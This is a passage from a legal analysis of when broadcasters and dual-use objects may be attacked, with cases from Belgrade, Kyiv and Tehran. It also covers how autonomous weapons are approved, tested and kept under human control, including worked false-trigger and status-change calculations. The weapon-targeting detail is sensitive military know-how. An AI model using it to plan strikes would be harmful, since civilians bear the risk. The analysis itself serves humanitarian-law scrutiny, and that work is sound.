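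Sustaining morale does not make a station a military objective. Patriotic songs and reassuring news may help a population endure a war, but so may schools, newspapers and religious services, and a rule allowing attacks on all of them would leave little protected. The committee also doubted that undermining the morale of the armed forces would by itself justify an attack. By contrast, an announcement ordering reservists to report to their units is a military instruction, even though anyone can hear it, so the attacker would have to assess what it contributes to mobilisation and whether the army has other ways of reaching its reservists.

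Propaganda is meant to shape what people believe about the war, and it may well be false or hateful. Its military effect is rarely definite, because it influences military operations only through the beliefs and choices of millions of people. NATO's argument that propaganda directly supports military action has some basis, since governments need public support to keep fighting. But accepting that argument would expose most wartime media to attack, including many of the attacker's own stations.

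Both the committee and Amnesty International cited the case of Hans Fritzsche, who ran the radio division of the Nazi propaganda ministry. The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted him in 1946, finding that he had aimed to rouse support for Hitler and the war effort, not to incite atrocities. The judgment helps to separate propaganda from incitement, but it is less helpful on targeting because the tribunal was deciding his criminal guilt, not whether his transmitters were military objectives.

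The committee wrote that a station used to incite crimes, as in Rwanda, is a legitimate target. Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines played a fundamental part in inciting the 1994 genocide, and few people would object to silencing such a station. But the committee did not explain how incitement meets the Article 52(2) test for a military objective, which has no exception for incitement. EJIL: Talk! treats incitement as a ground for attack whether or not the station is a military objective.

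The ordinary test works if soldiers or militias are using broadcasts to find and kill people, because the station is helping to direct an armed operation. It is harder to apply when a broadcast incites neighbours to kill each other far from any fighting, because the killings may not be part of anyone's "military action". An attacker would need either a broad reading of that phrase or a justification from outside the article. In both cases the station has to incite serious crimes, not just express hostility towards the enemy.

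### The strikes in Kyiv and Tehran

Russia hit Kyiv's television tower on 1 March 2022. The attack killed at least five people, interrupted some broadcasts and damaged the control room and a substation, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2022). Most Ukrainian channels seemed to be working normally about an hour later, the news site SpaceWar reported.

The Russian defence ministry said it was acting to end "information attacks on Russia". It named technological facilities of Ukraine's security service and an army psychological operations centre as targets, and said the strike had disabled the Kyiv TV tower's instrument room. Interfax's *Russian forces disable instrument room of Kyiv TV tower* reports no claim by the ministry that the tower carried military signals. An army unit's own equipment could be a military objective, but Russia would have had to show a link between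 that equipment and the tower. Without such a link, stopping "information attacks" amounts to attacking a station for what it broadcasts.

Israel gave a better legal ground for its strike on Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, on 16 June 2025, but it also gave others. The strike interrupted a live news programme. Airwars, which records civilian harm, counts four dead: three IRIB employees and a driver who had brought a member of parliament to the studio. At a briefing that evening, Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2025) called the building a communications centre that served Iran's military under civilian cover. If that was true, the building could be a military objective whatever IRIB was broadcasting.

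In the briefing, the spokesman cited only "our intelligence" as evidence and did not identify any equipment, military unit or type of message. A government may have good reasons to protect its sources, so the lack of detail does not show that the claim was false, but outsiders cannot check the claim without it.

Other Israeli statements concerned what IRIB broadcast. Shortly before the strike, Defence Minister Israel Katz said that Iran's "propaganda and incitement megaphone" was about to disappear, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel attack on Tehran hits Iran state TV during live broadcast*. The day after the strike, an IDF spokesman justified it by saying the broadcaster had spread anti-Israel propaganda for decades and called for genocide.

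EJIL: Talk! concluded that Katz's justification fails and that the strike was unlawful unless Israel could show that the station was being used for military purposes. One reader, Richard Horowitz, objected that Katz was describing the station, not explaining why Israel had attacked it, and that the IDF had given the military justification 34 minutes after Katz's post. His reading of the post is fair, but it does not account for the spokesman's remarks the next day.

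A UN fact-finding mission and a UN special rapporteur said in a statement on ReliefWeb that the strike appeared to violate the principle of distinction. *Targeting Iranian State Television*, by the Israeli policy institute JPPI, takes the opposite view on the grounds that a broadcaster involved in military activity is not immune. Both positions are compatible with the same rule and depend on whether Iran's forces were using the building, which the public evidence does not settle.

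Israel attacked IRIB again in March 2026 and again combined the two grounds. Dawn reports that Israel said the Revolutionary Guards directed the centre's activities and the broadcaster had called for Israel's destruction. IRIB said its broadcasts continued without disruption, according to Sinar Daily's *Explosions near Iran's state television HQ but no broadcast disruption* (2026). IRIB's chief later claimed that attacks during the 2026 war had hit more than 50 of its facilities, according to TRT World's *Iran state broadcaster says more than 50 of its facilities hit* (2026). The attackers would have needed separate evidence for each facility.

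The quick return of programmes in Belgrade, Kyiv and Tehran is strong evidence against any claim that silencing a station brought a military advantage. It is much weaker evidence against a claim that the building housed military communications, because a presenter can move to another studio in minutes while a destroyed military switchboard stays out of action for weeks.

### What an antenna can reveal

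Suppose two identical television masts stand on hills outside a city, and one also passes data between air-defence batteries. A drone's camera would show the same steel frame and dishes on each. The army might also move its data to an underground cable overnight. The mast it had used would then no longer be a military objective, but it would look the same.

A sensor that detects radio signals could do better if the army used a distinctive military transmission. This method would be unreliable in a network like the one NATO described in Yugoslavia, where commercial equipment carried military traffic. The messages might also be encrypted, or travel by cable to a building whose antenna transmits only entertainment. Analysts may be able to trace the traffic by combining intercepts with other intelligence, but that takes much more information than the weapon can measure as it approaches.

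Software could also transcribe a broadcast and flag threats or slurs, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether a speaker was inciting a massacre, reporting someone else's words or broadcasting vicious propaganda. The Nuremberg judges needed a trial to decide what Fritzsche had intended, and they accepted that he had sometimes spread false news and expressed antisemitic views.

A target profile for broadcasting masts would match civilian stations as readily as military relays. A person therefore has to identify who uses the particular station for military purposes, what equipment they use and what the enemy would lose without it. If the military value lies in a relay on the roof or an unstaffed transmitter outside the city, the attacker has to consider striking that instead of a studio full of people.

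That person should also record the reason for the attack before it happens. NATO and Israel each gave both military and propaganda reasons in public, so it is hard to know what the people who approved the strikes had weighed.

### Effective advance warning

Journalists and technicians at a state broadcaster are normally civilians, even if the building is a military objective, so the attacker must count their deaths as incidental harm. Article 57(2)(c) of the Protocol also requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". To be effective, a warning has to reach the people in danger, give them enough information to act on and leave them time to get away.

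NATO's warnings before the Belgrade strike were poor by this standard. On 8 April 1999, one officer called RTS a legitimate target. The next day, NATO's spokesman said the alliance would not target television transmitters directly. On 12 April, he wrote to a journalists' federation that NATO struck towers only if they formed part of military facilities. A technician who followed these statements could reasonably have concluded that the studios were safe.

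Eason Jordan, the president of CNN International, told Amnesty International that a NATO official had telephoned him in early April to say that an attack on RTS was under way and that CNN's staff should leave. Jordan replied that many people would die. The official then persuaded NATO to call off the mission, apparently about half an hour before the aircraft would have arrived. Western news organisations afterwards told their correspondents to stay away from the building, but NATO gave the RTS staff no specific warning of the attack on 23 April.

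The committee thought the notice might still have been sufficient, partly because some Yugoslav officials seem to have expected the strike. This reasoning is unconvincing, because an official's private expectation does not help a makeup artist who has heard nothing about it. The committee itself accepted that the officials' knowledge did not release NATO from its duty to warn civilians.

In June 2002, a Belgrade court convicted the former RTS director, Dragoljub Milanović, of failing to evacuate the 16 employees who died. CPJ's *Former RTS director convicted for failing to protect employees in NATO bombing* (2002) gives his sentence as ten years, while The Independent gives nine and a half. The conviction supports Blair's complaint that the Yugoslav side could have moved people out. It does not establish that NATO's warning was adequate or that the building was a military objective, because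 both sides can fail to protect the same civilians.

Russia's announcement in Kyiv was worse than a vague one because the targets it named beforehand did not include the television tower. A resident who took it seriously would have had no particular reason to avoid the tower.

Israel's warning in Tehran was much more effective. It covered a district of about 330,000 people, according to JURIST's *Press freedom advocates demand accountability after Israel bombs Iran state radio headquarters*, and the IDF said it had also made telephone calls. An IRIB journalist said managers forced staff out of the building about half an hour before the missiles hit. Some 2,000 people worked there in shifts, and around 30 stayed to keep the news on air. The evacuation probably saved many lives. But those who stayed did not lose their civilian status by ignoring the warning, and no warning can make a civilian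 station a lawful target.

The exception for circumstances that "do not permit" a warning mainly covers attacks that depend on surprise. NATO officials told Amnesty International that a specific warning about RTS would have endangered the pilots. An attacker using an uncrewed weapon could not give that reason, because nobody is on board. It might still argue that a warning would let the defenders shoot the weapon down or move the military equipment. That argument is stronger for a relay on a lorry than for a large headquarters, and it is weaker if the attacker can send another weapon when the first fails.

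A warning can also give the attacker new information, as the call to CNN did. If an autonomous weapon had been on its way to Belgrade that night, Jordan's answer could have saved the people in the building only if someone at NATO could still have stopped the weapon.

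## Deciding which targets can be approved in advance

Power stations and broadcasters are poor candidates for advance approval, because their legal status depends on facts that can change within hours and that a weapon's sensors cannot detect. Radars and warships are much better candidates. Based on this difference, the ICRC has proposed a rule that would allow armed forces to use autonomous weapon systems only against military objectives by nature. To strike anything else, a commander would have to choose the individual object, which in practice means strike approval.

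### The case for military objectives by nature

The argument builds on the ICRC's view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, so whoever activates it must judge every strike that could follow. Because that person does not yet know which particular object the weapon will strike, they have to judge a type of object, by asking whether every object in the area that matches the target profile will be a military objective when the weapon strikes it.

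A commander can confidently approve a type of target in advance only if objects of that type are likely to keep their legal status from the weapon's activation until impact. The ICRC argues that this is difficult or impossible to ensure unless the objects are military objectives by nature. Objects that are military objectives by location, purpose or use qualify only because of their circumstances, which can vary endlessly.

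A bus that briefly carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon hits it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for states discussing autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention, says this kind of risk is significantly lower with missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The ICRC has become firmer about the limit. ICRC (2022) offered it as one example of how states might restrict targets. By 2025 the ICRC was recommending it as a treaty rule, and in August 2026 it asked states to restore the limit to a draft text. It has always combined the limit with others on how long the weapon stays active, how large an area it covers and whether civilians are present.

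### When an attack begins

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I does not specify when an attack starts. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when the weapon is activated, and supports this by comparing autonomous weapons with mines. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, although it may explode months later.

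Other lawyers think an attack starts later. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a University of Exeter working paper, lists the main alternatives: the attack might begin when the weapon identifies something as a possible target, when it selects that object, or when it releases force. On these views, some legal duties must be met when no human is present, so the weapon has to either carry them out itself or bring a human back into the decision. Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, thinks that treating each firing as a separate attack would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

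Sari's own objection to the ICRC does not depend on the starting point. Article 57 requires an attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and he divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirming that the object in front of the weapon is such an object. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but nobody can confirm at activation that a particular vehicle is a launcher and not a lorry, because the weapon has not found a vehicle yet.

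Military practice supports Sari's view. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved target list does not complete the duty to verify it, and commanders must keep reassessing it until the attack. Sari also cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, in which the judges rejected the character of an area as a defence for attacks on the people in it.

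Sari then argues against the ICRC that if only humans may make the legal judgements in verification, and the last of these judgements cannot be made before activation, every autonomous weapon system is unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept. His solution is to let machines do any part of verification that they can do well enough.

The dilemma is less serious for some targets than others. Once a commander has established that only hostile air-defence radars could trigger a weapon in a particular valley, the weapon only has to compare a signal with a list. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, and it could reasonably count this as one. For the radar, Sari and the ICRC therefore reach much the same practical answer, though for different reasons. A weapon searching for lorries that carry soldiers would have to resolve a legal question, whether each lorry is a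 military objective, because that depends on whether soldiers are using it.

They disagree more about the future. According to Sari, the range of targets suitable for advance approval could grow as the technology improves. This is plausible where the difficulty is telling two vehicles apart, but much less so for power stations and warehouses, whose status depends on facts that no camera can record.

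A related dispute is over a reading of the law that could rule out advance approval even for radars. The law prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), some argue that this phrase can cover a class of targets, while others argue that for autonomous weapons it must mean one particular target. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the campaign group Article 36, describes these weapons as applying force to a "what", whereas a commander normally decides "where and when". If the law requires a decision about where and when for every strike, no type of target can be approved in advance. However, autonomous weapons have long been used against missiles and radars, which is good evidence that most states do not read the phrase so strictly.

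The timing problem also affects proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage until the weapon has found a particular target, and he describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send what it detects to a person, who decides. It can assess proportionality itself, though he says current systems are not sophisticated enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. An approval rule can use the first or third option. Breaking off attacks makes the weapon less useful, however, and in a town it may be impossible to avoid every risk to civilian property.

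### How long a target keeps its status

A simple model shows why the type of target matters so much. Somebody confirms that an object is in military use, and that use then ends at random after an average of τ hours. The chance that it has ended *t* hours after the confirmation is:

1 − e^(−t/τ)

The table applies this to three objects, using invented averages. A truck carries soldiers for six hours, a hotel houses troops for three days, and a radar remains a working military radar for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

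| Time since confirmation | Truck (τ = 6) | Hotel (τ = 72) | Radar (τ = 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 2 hours | 28% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 28% | 2.4% |

If a weapon hits two hours after the last check, there is more than a one in four chance that the soldiers have stopped using the truck. For the radar, the chance is about one in 500.

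The same formula can set a time limit. The risk stays below a chosen level *p* only if the weapon strikes within −τ ln(1 − p) hours. If the approving officer accepts a 1 per cent risk, the limit is less than four minutes for the truck, 43 minutes for the hotel and ten hours for the radar. No legal rule sets the level at 1 per cent, so the officer would have to justify the figure.

The risk grows from the moment somebody last confirmed the facts, which may be well before activation. If the report about the truck was already four hours old at launch and the weapon searches for another two, the chance that the military use has ended is 63 per cent. Each object also adds its own risk. If each of twenty radars has a 1 per cent chance of having changed, and they change independently, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one has changed. The combined risk matters because the ICRC wants the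 commander to be satisfied about every possible strike.

The model assumes that military use is equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has already lasted. Real use is often more regular. A bus taking soldiers on a three-hour journey will probably be in military use for those three hours, so a commander who knows the route can predict when that use will end much better than the formula can. The model also leaves out the possibility that soldiers will start using the truck again. Above all, it assumes that the weapon has found the right kind of object.

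### How often the weapon picks the wrong object

A rocket launcher can be a bad target for advance approval if it looks like something civilian, even though it is a military objective by nature and may remain one for months.

A hypothetical area contains 10 mobile rocket launchers and 2,000 civilian trucks. The weapon's software detects 95 per cent of the launchers, but it also misidentifies 1 per cent of the trucks as launchers. On average, 9.5 launchers and 20 trucks will trigger a strike, so only 32 per cent of the triggers are correct despite the software's low error rates. A single-warhead weapon that attacks the first match it finds would hit a truck about two times out of three.

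In another area, the same weapon searches for 10 military radars among 20 civilian transmitters with similar signals. With the same error rates, it responds on average to 9.5 radars and 0.2 civilian transmitters, so 98 per cent of its triggers are correct. This percentage is higher only because there are far fewer civilian objects that the weapon could confuse with the target.

These figures assume that the weapon examines each object once, can strike everything it matches, and has the same error rates in the field as in tests. They also assume that errors are independent. A weapon that circles for hours may scan the same truck several times in different light, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

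States have set different standards for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, the Norwegian manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The truck example, with a 32 per cent chance of being lawful, fails even the less demanding Norwegian standard. The radar example comfortably meets that standard and might well meet the French one, although no state has said what percentage counts as reasonable certainty. Sari thinks a fixed threshold would be a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm an error would do.

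For 95 per cent of its triggers to be correct among the 2,000 trucks, the software could mistake at most one truck in 4,000 for a launcher, a fortieth of the error rate in the example. Limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature is therefore not enough, and an approval rule also has to limit how many similar civilian objects may be in the area. The ICRC reaches the same result through the ban on indiscriminate attacks. In its view, a commander violates that ban by activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

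### Weapons already in use

The oldest autonomous weapons in regular service are the easiest to justify. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, protects ships from incoming missiles and aircraft. It searches for a threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It fires so soon after detection that the target's status has almost no chance to change, and a missile heading for a ship has no civilian use. Aircraft are a harder case because a civilian one might fly nearby.

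The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) lists the conditions that keep such defensive weapons under control. The weapons perform a single task and mainly engage projectiles and vehicles, users limit where and for how long the weapons operate, and a human can switch them off. An approval rule could apply the same conditions to weapons that search for targets.

The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, does search for targets. Sari describes it mainly from its manufacturer's account. Before launch, the operator programs it to fly to a chosen area, without needing to know where the radar is. The drone circles there and compares any radar signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems. It dives on a match, but aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. According to one account Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours and travel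 more than 300 miles.

The signal that triggers a Harpy is closely connected to the reason the radar is a military objective, so the radar is a relatively good candidate for advance approval. But the signal doesn't show whether there is a block of flats beside the radar, so the operator has to check for civilians across the whole search area before launch and allow for those who might arrive later.

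The ICRC describes torpedoes that lie in capsules under water for long periods and can then attack by themselves. Warships rarely stop being military objectives, but the merchant traffic around them can change completely over several weeks. Sending an underwater weapon an order to stop is also particularly difficult.

Newer weapons recognise targets by appearance. Rafael, an Israeli manufacturer, says that its SPICE-250 guided munition uses deep learning before the strike to learn what a type of target looks like, then compares this with the view from its camera. In standard use, the pilot chooses a particular target for each weapon. Rafael has said that its customers decide whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and that the company might add a feature that selects a second target automatically. With that feature, a change of settings could turn approval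 of a particular strike into advance approval of targets the pilot has not chosen.

Sari uses this weapon to imagine a more autonomous one that searches an area for mobile air defences and artillery, ranks what it finds and distributes its attacks. It would recognise an artillery piece by learned visual features, which are less directly connected to the target's military character than a radar's signal is. The software might have learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as the open ground where artillery usually stood in its training pictures.

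Manufacturers describe what these weapons are designed to do, but their descriptions are poor evidence of how often the weapons make mistakes. Battlefield reports may not show this either, because outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a human chose the target.

The ICRC says its limit is based on present practice. That practice is good evidence that armed forces could operate within the limit, but weaker evidence that they consider it a legal duty. They may have limited autonomous attacks to missiles, radars and warships only because older sensors could recognise little else.

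### Objections to the limit

An abandoned or burnt-out tank may still fit the target profile, although destroying it gains nothing. Designers could make the profile require a hot engine or recent movement as well as the right shape. The weapon would then not attack some lawful targets, such as a working tank with a cold engine, but a commander could approve strikes on those individually.

A tank whose crew wants to surrender is a harder case. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons can recognise surrender, and uses this to argue for a ban on those that target people directly. The same doubt applies to people inside a vehicle. A soldier firing from several kilometres away may also miss a surrender, but a human who is watching has some chance of noticing that the crew has climbed out and raised their hands.

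The limit also does not protect people living beside a radar. A radar on the roof of a block of flats is as much a military objective as one in a desert, but attacking it might kill dozens of civilians. For this reason, the ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This condition is very strict, since few battlefields are completely free of both. A less strict rule could allow advance approval if the expected harm would be proportionate even at the worst possible location in the area. Whoever approves the attack would have to assume that the weapon will strike the radar closest to people's homes and that this radar has the least military value.

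Critics can also object that the limit rewards an army for moving its soldiers in ordinary pickup trucks. Autonomous weapons would have to ignore the trucks, even though many of them might be lawful targets. The attacker could still strike a truck with individual approval if somebody can see it and communicate with the weapon. If jamming has cut the connection, the attacker would lose lawful targets. Without the limit, however, civilians who drive the same pickups would be at risk, and they usually cannot make their vehicles look different to a sensor.

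Some objects outside the limit have a stable military status. An army might use the same hotel as a barracks for a year, and the only bridge across a river might remain a military objective for a whole campaign. The formula for changing status would give much the same result for them as for the radar. But excluding them from advance approval has little downside, because they do not move, and autonomous search is mainly useful for targets that move or hide. A commander who knows where the hotel is can check its current use and approve a strike on that building.

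The phrase "by nature" also leaves room for evasion. A commander could, for instance, accept Yoram Dinstein's view that all refineries qualify. A written approval rule can avoid that argument by listing the permitted types, such as named models of radar and tank, and requiring strike approval for everything else.

The most ambitious objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who get tired and frightened. Sari argues that what matters legally is how well a person or machine verifies the target, and that nothing in Article 57 reserves this work entirely to humans. He would let a machine verify a target alone if it could do so well enough and waiting for a human would destroy most of the military advantage. But he also accepts that where humans can feasibly verify the target with greater confidence, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things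 being equal.

This may justify machine verification of an incoming missile, because a human could easily be too slow. But greater accuracy alone does not justify letting a machine work without a person. In the example with 2,000 trucks, the software produces about 9.5 correct triggers and 20 false ones. Suppose a person who is less accurate than the software checks every trigger before the weapon strikes, wrongly approving 3 per cent of trucks and wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of launchers. The weapon would then strike about nine launchers and, on average, 0.6 of a truck.

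The calculation assumes that the person and the software make unrelated mistakes. Both might misidentify a truck carrying long pipes, so the real improvement would be smaller. It could disappear if the person approves whatever the software suggests. Even so, software being more accurate than a soldier is not enough to justify leaving out the soldier, because the comparison should be between the software alone and the two together.

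### Legal review and field testing

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so the reviewer has to know what kinds of target the weapon will search for and in what surroundings. A weapon that can tell warships from merchant ships in the open sea may not be able to do so in a crowded port.

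In a legal review of an ordinary bomb, the reviewer can mostly leave the choice of target to the people who will use it. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice. The ICRC concluded in 2016 that reviewing such a weapon therefore requires a very high level of confidence that it can make that part of the choice lawfully. It also noted that there were no standard methods for testing these weapons and no agreement on how reliable they had to be, and that few states carried out legal reviews at all.

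The draft rules that states discussed in 2026 partly fill this gap. According to the ICRC's working paper, they call for testing in realistic and variable conditions, and for weapons that identify and select targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. They would also require that how these weapons function be traceable and explainable. Each state would still decide what error rate counts as adequate.

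Showing that a weapon has a low error rate takes many trials. If it examines *n* different civilian trucks and makes no mistakes, its testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. A perfect result with 300 trucks shows only that the rate is probably below 1 per cent, and a rate close to that would still produce about 20 false triggers among 2,000 trucks. To show that the weapon mistakes no more than one truck in 4,000, the testers would need about 12,000 trucks without an error. Filming ten trucks 1,200 times each would not be equivalent, because the weapon might fail on a model that was not among them.

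The test vehicles also have to resemble those in the area of use. Trucks in a farming region carry irrigation pipes and other loads that may never appear on a military test range. Testers need to vary the weather and time of day and find out how the weapon responds to decoys, false signals and jamming. The ICRC expects commanders to understand such effects before activating the weapon. An enemy will look for weaknesses that the testers missed, so a rate measured before a war may be too optimistic a few months into it.

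Tests should cover the weapon's ability to abort an attack as well as carry one out. If an approval depends on the weapon aborting when a person appears near the target, testers must measure how often it fails to detect the person. They must also find out how late an operator can cancel the strike and what the weapon does when it loses contact with the operator. The ICRC maintains that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

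A review can become out of date when the software changes. The ICRC considers a new review necessary after any modification that alters how a weapon works or affects its results. Adding a new radar signal to the Harpy's library could require a new review, because it changes what the weapon will attack. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that continue to learn after activation. Nobody can test in advance the version that will choose the target, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be unlawful in any setting. Armed forces can avoid much of this problem by training the software beforehand and preventing it from changing in use.

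The most useful result of a review would be a set of limits that the approving officer can apply. In the example with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and 95 per cent detection, at least 95 per cent of triggers will be correct only if there are no more than about five civilian trucks for each launcher. An officer with that limit and a recent traffic count could approve a search for launchers in an empty training area and refuse the same search, with the same weapon, along a motorway.

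## Setting who must approve a strike

An officer can approve a search for rocket launchers in an empty training area because the weapon's test results, a traffic count and a time limit establish most of the relevant facts before launch. For a gas-fired power station or a television mast, most of the relevant facts can still change after launch. States and lawyers disagree about whether existing law therefore requires strike approval for such targets or only a careful decision at activation. The law also does not specify which officer must decide, so armed forces specify this in their own orders.

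### Whether existing law requires strike approval

Supporters of a single judgement at activation can point to the wording of Article 57(2)(a). It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from "deciding to launch" one that would cause excessive incidental harm, which seems to place the human decision at launch. Armed forces have also long fired missiles at places nobody could see at the moment of impact.

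The United States is close to this position. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Varella, who works for a disarmament group that wants a treaty on these weapons, adds that many delegations found the phrase too weak. The American wording requires a person to decide conscientiously, but doesn't specify when they must decide or how much they must know about the individual target. A commander might judge in good faith on Monday that the substations in an area serve the enemy's army. If the army leaves on Tuesday and a weapon hits a substation on Wednesday, the commander may still have met that standard.

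Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, sets out the opposing view in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. She argues that the law requires value judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack, so the user must have control when using the weapon, including during the attack. Earlier decisions, made while developing or buying the weapon, cannot replace that control. She does not ask for human consent to every strike, but would combine limits on targets, time and area with measures to keep civilians away and, where necessary, supervision. Such limits may be enough for a radar in an empty valley, but nobody could tell from a tight limit around a power station whether the air base is drawing on it today.

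Article 57 also does not specify who must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Defenders of early judgement can argue that a mistake becomes apparent only to somebody who is watching the target, and that the article does not expressly require anyone to keep watching. This argument is weak if the attacker could have kept a data link to the weapon but chose not to, because the attacker must also take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods.

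The Protocol requires an attacker to verify the target and assess proportionality, but it does not prescribe strike approval as a procedure. With a dual-use object, an attacker can rarely do either without identifying the object and checking how its users currently depend on it. A person who identifies the object, makes that check and then authorises the attack has given strike approval. On this reading, the law indirectly requires strike approval for most power stations and broadcasters, because the attacker has no other practical way to comply.

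States have not agreed on a written rule that a person must approve a strike. In September 2026, US and Russian diplomats removed a provision from a draft UN text that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report. The deletion makes it difficult to claim that states generally accept such a duty. It does not prove that existing law lacks one, since negotiators may refuse to write down a rule for many reasons.

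Strike approval can come hours before impact. A general who studies the latest grid data at six o'clock and authorises a missile against one named power station has given strike approval, even if the missile arrives at eight. The approval should therefore state which object it covers and when it expires.

### Planners, deciders and ranks

An attack on a gas plant may involve an analyst who estimates the air base's fuel, an engineer who estimates the repair time, a colonel who proposes the target, a general who authorises it and a lieutenant who launches the weapon. The colonel plans the attack and the general decides on it, so Article 57(2) clearly applies to both. The lieutenant has little left to decide but must still stop if something is obviously wrong.

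If the general approves strikes in advance on any radar of a certain model and lets the lieutenant choose the valley and the hour, the lieutenant's choices determine which objects the weapon can hit. The lieutenant is therefore one of the people who decide upon the attack, and needs the information for that decision. An approval rule should specify who may set the search area, since a junior officer could otherwise turn a narrow permission into a broad one.

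A platoon commander watching a truck through binoculars may know far more about it than a general does. A higher headquarters is useful when the decision depends on information from elsewhere. It can consult engineers and lawyers, compare the gas plant with other targets in the region, and judge what a blackout would contribute to the whole campaign. Its commander is also less likely to overrate the strike than one whose own soldiers are under fire.

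Referring a decision upward delays it and gives it to someone further from the target. By the time a general has read a summary about the truck, the soldiers may have left it. The approval level should therefore depend largely on who has the necessary knowledge or can get it. An officer near the truck can usually judge whether to strike it, but a strike on a gas plant needs approval from somebody who can obtain grid data and compare the civilian harm with the military plan. For nuclear power stations, the severity of the possible harm is a further reason to require higher approval, and both the British declaration and the ICRC's commentary call for high-level decisions.

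### Lists, harm estimates and thresholds

Armed forces can turn these choices into lists and numerical limits. A no-strike list records places, such as hospitals, that forces may not attack without a special decision. A restricted list contains lawful targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, such as at night or with a higher headquarters' consent. A gas plant might start on the no-strike list and move to the restricted list once staff establish that it is a military objective. Someone with the right authority has to approve that move, and reverse it if the military use ends. Neither list can be complete, so a power station's absence from both doesn't show that it is a lawful target.

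A commander's authority may also depend on an estimate of civilian casualties. Staff work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments would reach and how many civilians are likely to be within that range. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the commander has to refer the strike to a higher authority.

A threshold based only on immediate civilian deaths can send the wrong strikes to a higher commander. If the threshold were ten deaths, a strike on a television studio with 30 people inside would be referred, but a night strike on a gas-fired power plant with two technicians would not, even though the blackout might kill far more than 30 people over the following month. Staff could add indirect deaths to the estimate, but those are hard to predict, and a commander who wanted to avoid a referral could choose optimistic assumptions. It is simpler to refer every strike on a dual-use object,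 regardless of the estimate.

Autonomous weapons create another gap because a commander can approve several strikes with one activation. Suppose a commander launches eight munitions to search for targets, and each strike could kill up to three civilians. Each strike is below the threshold of ten, but together they could kill up to 24. The threshold should therefore apply to the total.

A casualty threshold only determines who must approve a strike. Two civilian deaths may be excessive if the military gain is trivial, and a strike that exceeds the threshold may still be lawful. Officers who treat the threshold as a permitted number of deaths have skipped the proportionality assessment.

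Self-defence is a difficult exception. A commander whose troops are under fire needs to act immediately, and the law does not require soldiers to wait for a senior officer's approval before defending themselves. But if the authority to act in self-defence covers everything on the restricted list, a junior commander can destroy a protected or dual-use object when there is least time to check it. A rule could let the commander attack a machine gun on the roof of a pumping station, but require higher approval for any strike that would destroy the station.

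Such systems also need staff, because referring a difficult strike upward achieves little if nobody at the higher headquarters has the time or knowledge to examine it. The Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum of 9 June, still lists the US instruction on civilian harm of 21 December 2023 as a reference, which suggests that the instruction remained in force. By then, however, the Pentagon's civilian protection centre had lost most of its people, according to the report that The Intercept described.

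### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs American autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human to approve each strike. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department replaced it with the present edition on 25 January 2023.

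Three officials review most new systems before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the review before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon can finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it cannot, will stop or prompt the operator for more input.

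That last requirement would help enforce an advance approval, because a radar-hunting drone would have to stop when its allowed time ran out. But the reviewers do not decide how much time or space a commander should allow on a given day.

Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects
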